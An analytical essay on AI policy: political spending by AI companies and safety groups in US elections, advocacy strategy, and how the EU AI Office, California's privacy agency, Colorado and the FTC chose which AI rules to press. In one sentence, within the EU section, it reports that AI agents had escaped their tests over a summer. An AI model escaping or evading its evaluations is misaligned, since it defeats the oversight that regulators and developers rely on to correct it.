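*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, a September report from the Campaign Legal Center, lists Anthropic and OpenAI together under the heading "Big AI". According to the report, a small group of companies and investors with a clear interest in how Congress regulates them has given more than $180 million to political groups. A staffer who has read it could reasonably ask whether an organization that benefits from Anthropic's money wants rules that would protect the public or rules that Anthropic can already meet and its rivals can't.

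ARI is the safety group most exposed to the effects of election spending because its president, Carson, also co-founded Public First and helps run a network that can spend money for or against candidates. Lawmakers' offices that take advice from ARI know this. It probably makes lawmakers quicker to return Carson's calls, but it may also make them less sure that ARI's view of a bill is independent. If they see the safety field as one movement, groups with no connection to Anthropic lose credibility too.

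Public First's defenders can point out that Anthropic restricted its gift to policy work. The restriction keeps the gift itself from being spent on elections, but the gift can still free up other money for them. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's research and press work, the nonprofit can ask its other donors to give to the super PACs instead.

They can also argue that without Anthropic, Leading the Future would have been unopposed. Kovacevich's account partly weakens this argument, because he thinks the industry formed its network in response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. But the SB 1047 fight had already given investors a reason to organise, so Leading the Future might well have appeared anyway.

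The groups' most convincing reply would be to press for something Anthropic opposes, which might include stricter limits on its own most capable models. In Morris's model of advice, an adviser gains the most credibility from a recommendation that a biased adviser would never make. Opposing federal preemption doesn't meet that test, because Amodei has also called it "too blunt" (Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026)).

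### One party's cause

The election results give some support to Jason Green-Lowe's old worry that AI safety would become one party's issue. Most of Public First's winners are Democrats, and nearly all the people the populists attacked were Republicans. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said, "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He had an obvious interest in making regulation sound difficult, but he was right that Democrats can't pass it alone.

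The Republicans safety groups need will have watched Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas lose after pro-regulation groups targeted them. They might decide that opposing AI rules is politically dangerous, or they might equally decide that people who talk about AI safety want Republicans to lose, and stop listening even to groups that had nothing to do with the attacks. Transformer's tracker labels both Public First and the populist groups "pro-safety", and a busy senator may not distinguish between them either.

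Public First has a Republican arm and supported Republicans in several states, and it can hardly be blamed for a national swing. Ricketts, who received about $250,000 from it in his primary, is still in the Senate. Guardrails Alliance can cite its campaign against Gomez. Both groups made real attempts at balance, but the Republicans who lost can't vote for legislation. The network also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican whom Rutinel beat, so it was bound to lose some of its bipartisan reputation.

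### When legislators avoid the subject

Leicht argues that high-profile spending in any race turns it into a contest about AI, and that candidates respond by saying nothing. He reports that congressional leaders encouraged members not to take a stand. If supporting a bill invites ads from Leading the Future and opposing it invites ads from the other side, silence looks safest, even to a legislator who fears both networks equally. Legislators could have drawn the same conclusion from ARI's ads against Lori Trahan.

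By November, staying silent on AI had become less attractive to politicians. Dozens of Democrats won after running against the technology industry. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects lawmakers to fear voters more than pro-AI money. Some of the candidates Leading the Future supported seem to agree. The network spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he came out in favour of state AI regulation.

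However, most of this talk was about electricity prices, jobs and billionaires. A candidate can attack data centres in every speech without saying whether developers should hire outside auditors. Surveys from earlier in the year suggest why she might not bring up auditing. Rogelberg cites research by the pollster David Shor's firm that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though AI had risen faster than any other issue. So Leicht's warning looks out of date for AI in general but may still hold for the technical bills that safety groups care about most. Nobody can count the legislators who considered sponsoring one of these bills and quietly dropped the idea.

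### Guardrails Action's threat

In October, Guardrails Action, apparently the advocacy counterpart of Guardrails Alliance, sent politicians a set of demands and said that those who didn't commit to safety regulations would face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

For the threat to work, a candidate has to believe that the group can hurt her, but not what it says about AI. Guardrails Alliance had enough money to make the threat credible. White reports that it spent $612,000 against Buckhout, and its campaigns against Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint together cost more than $1 million.

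But a pledge made under threat of attack ads is weak evidence of what a candidate wants, because candidates who only want to avoid the ads would sign it along with those who want strict AI rules. Once in office, a candidate who signed only to avoid the ads could keep her word by voting for the weakest bill that satisfies the pledge. Much of what matters to safety groups is settled in drafting, such as which incidents a company must report, and legislators and their staff take advice on those details from people they trust.

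A new group could fairly answer that it has no established trust to lose, and that Leading the Future made threats first. If a legislator hears threats only from industry, a counter-threat may leave her freer to vote as she thinks best. It might also make quieter groups such as Encode look more reasonable, as in the radical-flank experiments, as long as lawmakers know those groups didn't write the letter. One group could not easily both threaten lawmakers and advise them, because a staffer who has just read its threat will hear its next piece of friendly advice differently.

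### One network or many?

Employees of AI companies may soon have far more money to donate, because OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public. Leicht expects many of these employees to want to spend on AI policy but to find only a handful of organisations able to use the money well. He proposes that donors build a varied set of groups that disagree with each other and appeal to different politicians. One might combine tight national security controls on frontier models with free markets for everything else, while another might campaign for a pause.

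He argues that a conservative presidential candidate may listen to a hawkish group but refuse to meet one with roots in the Democratic establishment. Donors also disagree about what would make AI safe, so a few large networks can't represent them all. He adds that a single cluster of organisations is easy to attack, while money spread across many unrelated groups would give opponents no obvious target. In New York, each network had to fight wherever the other did, because a win for one damaged the other's reputation.

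Leicht also sets out the case for concentration and says it deserves to be taken seriously. On this view, Democrats will lead on technology regulation, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. Donors should therefore fund one coherent strategy that works with those allies. A large network can also credibly promise to defend a legislator under attack, which ten small ones can't.

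He argues that donors get very different returns from persuading politicians to care about AI safety and from getting them elected. Persuading a politician takes a fitting message and some evidence of support, and extra money soon adds little. Elections are so expensive that even $19 million wasn't enough to elect Bores. He therefore thinks donors should persuade as many politicians as possible before they fund any more big contests.

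Part of Leicht's argument became more persuasive in November. A federal law will need votes from some Republican senators, so a group that can talk to them is probably worth more than another Democratic primary campaign. But Leicht is too confident that having a variety of groups would disarm critics. Federal filings name super PACs' donors, and journalists would quickly notice if ten dissimilar groups all took money from Anthropic employees. A sceptical senator might find that more deceptive than a single, openly funded network. The variety would reassure her only if some of the money also came from different kinds of people.

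New Democratic Party rules also favour policy advocacy over candidate advertising. In November the Democratic National Committee decided that candidates in its official debates for the 2028 nomination must agree to denounce ads by super PACs and 501(c)(4) organisations that support a candidate or attack that candidate's Democratic rivals. The rule doesn't cover campaigns purely about policy, so a donor who wants to influence the primary could do more with briefings, polling and issue campaigns than with another super PAC.

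Leicht's plan would take time as well as money because Washington offices distrust newcomers. He therefore tells donors to announce early what they would fund, and asks existing foundations to find founders and test messages now. He thinks the experienced political staff who could lead the new groups are open to persuasion about AI but won't take orders on tactics, so donors would have to accept deals they dislike. One such group might well have endorsed Trahan's June draft while ARI was paying for ads against it.

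## How do regulators choose which AI rules to press?

Like a campaign group, an agency that enforces AI rules has more work than its staff can do, but it has less freedom to choose what to work on. A legislature sets its tasks, often with deadlines, and the agency has to give legal reasons for its decisions. Companies can challenge those decisions in court, and legislators who dislike the results can cut the agency's budget or take away some of its powers.

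Losing tends to hurt an agency more than an advocacy group. A group whose bill fails can bring it back the next year, and lawmakers learn little about the group from the defeat. When an agency loses in court, the ruling may limit what the agency can do in every later case.

Some invented numbers show how this changes the choice. Suppose rule A would do 10 units of good but has only a 40% chance of surviving a court challenge, while rule B would do 4 units and has a 90% chance. An advocate with nothing to lose should press A, which has an expected value of 4, against 3.6 for B. But suppose a defeat would also weaken the agency's other powers, at a loss of 6 units. For the agency, the two rules are then worth:

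Rule A: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4

Rule B: 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.0

The agency should start with B, even if it agrees with the advocate about how much good each rule would do. Its caution is therefore weak evidence that industry has captured it, though a captured agency would also cite legal risk.

### Carpenter's account of agency reputation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, developed the best-known account of how agencies protect their standing, largely by studying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, spread across many audiences. Carpenter divides it into four parts:

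- performance, or whether the agency gets results;
- expertise, or whether it understands the technology it regulates;
- procedure, or whether it follows the law and treats companies fairly;
- morality, or whether it protects people and has decent aims.

The FDA's most famous success involved all four. In 1960 and 1961 its reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer hadn't shown that it was safe. It turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA the power to demand proof that new drugs worked.

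Most agency decisions please some audiences and annoy others. Companies may care most about fair procedure, while parents may care more about quick results than how the agency gets them. Carpenter's account suggests that an agency will focus most on the audiences that can hurt it and on whichever part of its reputation critics are attacking.

An agency will probably start by enforcing rules where violations are easy to prove, its authority is clear and the public is on its side. It will probably put off rules that need technical standards it doesn't have, or that a court might strike down. A good reputation should make politicians less willing to restrain the agency, although researchers have seldom tested whether it protects an agency's powers.

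The idea that regulators act to protect their reputations is hard to disprove, because almost any decision can be made to fit it afterwards. An agency that acts quickly may be protecting a reputation for performance, and one that waits may be protecting a reputation for following procedure. What officials said at the time and the order of events are better evidence of why an agency yielded.

### The European Commission: one set of rules delayed, another enforced

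The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. It sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or controls a safety feature in a medical device, and separate duties for general-purpose models, including the frontier models behind chatbots and AI agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and national authorities enforce most of the rest.

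In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. That November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that included a long delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then negotiated the final text, so the Commission shares responsibility for the result. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

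| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
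| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The official explanation is mostly practical. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. But the European Commission had also proposed the regulation as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden.

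We can only infer that the companies' letter caused the delay. The letter came first, but the standards were also late, and officials would have had trouble enforcing duties that nobody had yet explained how to meet. Either the letter or the late standards could have been enough to cause the delay.

The delay may also exempt more of the systems sold after the duties begin. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Companies now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to put such systems on the market. Legislators also moved AI in machinery to separate product rules, and no longer require companies to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy.

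The same package made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that come from the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The amendments also set out its powers over these systems, including inspections and legally binding commitments from companies. Legislators told the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff, but left the funding to the EU's normal budget process.

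From 2 August the AI Office could demand documents from model providers, test their models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal information requests that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

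One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the office. Carpenter's account fits the second set well. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, so the office ran little risk of being wrong, and it had already offered these companies the gentler option of informal talks.

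The safety requests needed more expertise, but they followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped their tests. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission was building secure facilities to test models itself. In July the Commission had fined Google €890 million under a different law, so companies also had recent evidence that it would fine an American firm.

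A simpler explanation for the order of enforcement is that legislators chose the 2 August 2026 date in 2024. The Commission's own decision was to keep that date when it asked to postpone the others. A code of practice for model providers had also been available since July 2025, so these companies couldn't object that they lacked guidance on how to comply.

The new ban on non-consensual AI-generated sexual images was an even safer rule to press, because hardly anyone will defend the apps it covers. On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission made the request under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms.

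The Omnibus shows that an agency can gain powers in the same law that delays some of its rules. But nobody has shown that legislators granted the new powers in exchange for the delay, and they might have granted them anyway. It is also too early to know whether companies will ask for more time. Under the preamble, the Commission is to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays. If the standards and guidance are late again, companies can repeat the argument that worked in 2026.

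The delay set back a group working on discrimination in hiring by sixteen months but had little effect on one working on catastrophic risk, because the duties on advanced models cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes. That month the act's official advisory forum elected a co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, giving non-commercial groups a regular route to the AI Office that doesn't depend on winning a vote in Parliament.

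### California's privacy agency and its automated-decision rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency spent more than three years drafting rules on automated decisions. Early drafts would have made companies assess the risks of many automated systems that use personal information, including those that target advertising based on people's online activity. They would also have given people the right to find out about automated decisions and opt out of them.

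Business groups said the rules would cost too much, and legislators said the agency was taking over their job. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reports that companies and their representatives submitted 90% of the comments the agency received before it held listening sessions around the state. The agency also had a deadline. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) explains that it had begun the formal process in November 2024 and had a year to finish or start again.

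On 4 April 2025 the board told staff to narrow the draft. It approved a revised version unanimously on 1 May and a final one on 24 July. Staff estimated that the May changes would cut companies' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses the rules had originally covered would no longer have to comply.

The agency dropped behavioural advertising and decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from its rules, along with every mention of "artificial intelligence". It kept protections for automated decisions about lending, housing, jobs, education and health care. Companies must still assess risks in some cases, but Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* points out that they needn't publish the results, and that the agency sees them only if it asks.

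The new definition of an automated decision may matter most. Supporters of stronger rules worry that an employer could avoid the rules by saying its software only advises a human manager. The agency would then have to show that the manager approved whatever the software recommended, which is hard to prove from outside the company.

The agency said it wanted simpler rules and lower costs. Governor Gavin Newsom argued in a letter to the board that it could carry out the 2020 ballot measure that paved the way for the agency "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". The rules also carried constitutional risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court had blocked a California law requiring companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because the law probably violated free speech. Privacy World reports that the revisions addressed possible constitutional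 problems with the risk assessments.

Critics pointed instead to industry pressure. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told CalMatters that the rules got weaker with each draft and that this seemed to track that pressure. But the agency's leadership had also changed. Vinhcent Le, who had led the drafting, had left the board, and Ashkan Soltani had left as executive director. One of the strongest objections came from Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had co-sponsored the privacy law, so his part in the retreat is hard to attribute to hostility to the agency.

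The retreat let the agency finish its rules before the deadline. It is unclear whether it also protected the agency's other powers, because there is no public sign that legislators were about to remove any. Pressure continued after the first cuts. Newsom sent his letter later in April, but he was backing a rollback that the board had already asked staff to prepare, so the letter isn't good evidence that the first concession encouraged him to demand more.

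Between the two spring meetings, nearly 30 unions, digital rights groups and privacy groups wrote to the board urging it to keep regulating AI. After losing that argument, they could comment on the narrower draft until 2 June or take the issue to the legislature. At the meeting where it weakened the rules, the board itself endorsed four bills, including one to protect data from devices connected to the brain. Endorsing a bill doesn't risk overstepping an agency's mandate in the way that writing a rule does.

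But advocates gained little on automated decisions by going to the legislature. Legislators had told the agency to leave AI to them, but the main bill that would have covered the same issues, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, stalled later in 2025 for the third year running. An advocate who hears a legislator say that agencies should leave AI to the legislature should ask which bill the legislator will support instead.

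### Colorado's legislators replace their own law

In Colorado, legislators and the governor chose which AI rules to press, and the regulator had only a small role. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the first comprehensive state AI law despite expressing reservations. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters.

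Colorado legislators tried and failed to rewrite the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session. They did delay its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026). In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

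Attorney General Phil Weiser, who was responsible for enforcing the law, said he wouldn't do so that summer while new legislation was on the way. The decision was easy for him because he would otherwise have been defending the law in court against the federal government when his own legislature was about to replace it.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what the legislature removed:

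- the duty of care to avoid discrimination;
- the requirement that companies using high-risk AI run a risk management programme;
- their assessments of how each system might affect people;
- reports to the attorney general.

From January 2027, companies will instead have to tell people when an automated system has materially influenced an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result can correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to Holland & Knight (2026), one new provision is stricter on business because it voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's discriminatory use of these systems.

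Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, explained at the signing, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), which also reports that he had brought more interested parties into the talks. Polis had publicly supported the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Weiser had opposed it.

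Colorado legislators had already tried twice to weaken the law, and had postponed it, before either xAI or the Justice Department went to court, so the lawsuit does not fully explain why the state backed down. It may have helped the third attempt pass, because the state now risked losing in court as well as upsetting employers. How much it mattered is unclear from Rodriguez's and Polis's remarks.

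The retreat didn't end the federal pressure on Colorado. On 1 July, seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the 2024 law as its example of a state law that federal law might override. The FTC may have written most of its text before May, so its choice of example doesn't show that the concession invited a new demand. The new law may have helped the state more in court, where EPIC thought it could make some or all of xAI's claims moot, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could still delay the new law.

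Advocates have one more chance to influence what the law does in practice, because Weiser has to write detailed rules before January. The rules can't bring back the duty of care, but they could affect how useful the notices are. Influencing them is a smaller and more technical job than campaigning for a bill, and it suits groups with lawyers better than groups with large mailing lists.

### The Federal Trade Commission takes on state laws

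The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress had refused to stop states from regulating AI, but in Executive Order 14365 the president told the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" would conflict with federal law. On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement.

According to the proposal, people expect an AI system to aim for an accurate answer, so a company that secretly steers the system towards some other goal may be deceiving them. If a state law requires this steering, obeying it may violate Section 5. The state law would then conflict with federal law and be "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so.

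Suppose hiring software ranks women lower because it learned from an employer's past decisions, and the developer adjusts the rankings to comply with a state discrimination law. On the FTC's theory, the adjustment could count as a distortion that customers ought to know about, even though the state considers the original rankings the problem.

The motives here take less guesswork than in the other cases. The FTC (2026) cited consumers' reasonable expectations of objectivity, but it also mentioned the president's order in its press release, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the policy would advance Donald Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the order gave the FTC 90 days, so the proposal came almost four months late. The delay might mean that officials doubted the theory, or only that they were busy.

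Carpenter's account helps explain why an agency would take this risk. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so the remaining members had good reason to treat the White House as the audience that could hurt them most. But the FTC is relying on a reputation for protecting consumers that it built over decades with other audiences. Judges may be less willing to defer to its view of what counts as deception if they think the president dictated it. State attorneys general, who often work with the FTC on fraud cases, may also trust it less.

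The proposal doesn't change the FTC's formal powers. In a policy statement, an agency tells companies how it intends to use the powers it already has. To apply the theory, the FTC would still have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court. The text was still a proposal on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Leaving the draft unfinished may suit the FTC. Courts generally review only an agency's final decisions, so states would struggle to challenge it. The draft might still make a cautious company hesitate to change its software to comply with a state law, though there is no public evidence that this has happened. If the FTC brought a case and lost, the ruling could narrow Section 5, making it harder for later commissioners to use it against an AI company that had lied about its safety testing.

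Privacy and digital rights groups responded with legal arguments. EPIC disputes the middle step of the theory in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), arguing that obeying a state consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that a company breaking such a law is more likely to be deceiving people. It also accuses the FTC of trying to bypass Congress and asks it to rescind the statement. EPIC had criticised Colorado in May for weakening its law, and by the end of July it was defending states' right to have such laws at all.

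A joint comment published by the EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the FTC would become a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, which would violate the First Amendment. The comment also warns of "jawboning", in which officials use vague threats to get companies to do what the government couldn't legally order. This argument could appeal to conservatives who objected when earlier administrations pressed social media companies to remove posts.

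Frontier safety groups had less reason to join in. The FTC's theory barely applies to the reporting and audit duties in the state laws they care about, because those duties don't change what a model tells its users. The groups would have more to fear if a court accepted the broader idea that an agency can override state laws by reinterpreting an old statute, because another agency could then try the same against California's SB 53.

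Safety groups also had other uses for their time in July 2026. The White House was privately discussing voluntary standards with AI companies and considering a new watchdog for frontier models, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The watchdog would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. A safety group with one spare lawyer that month would have done better to work on the watchdog's design and leave the FTC to EPIC and the EFF.
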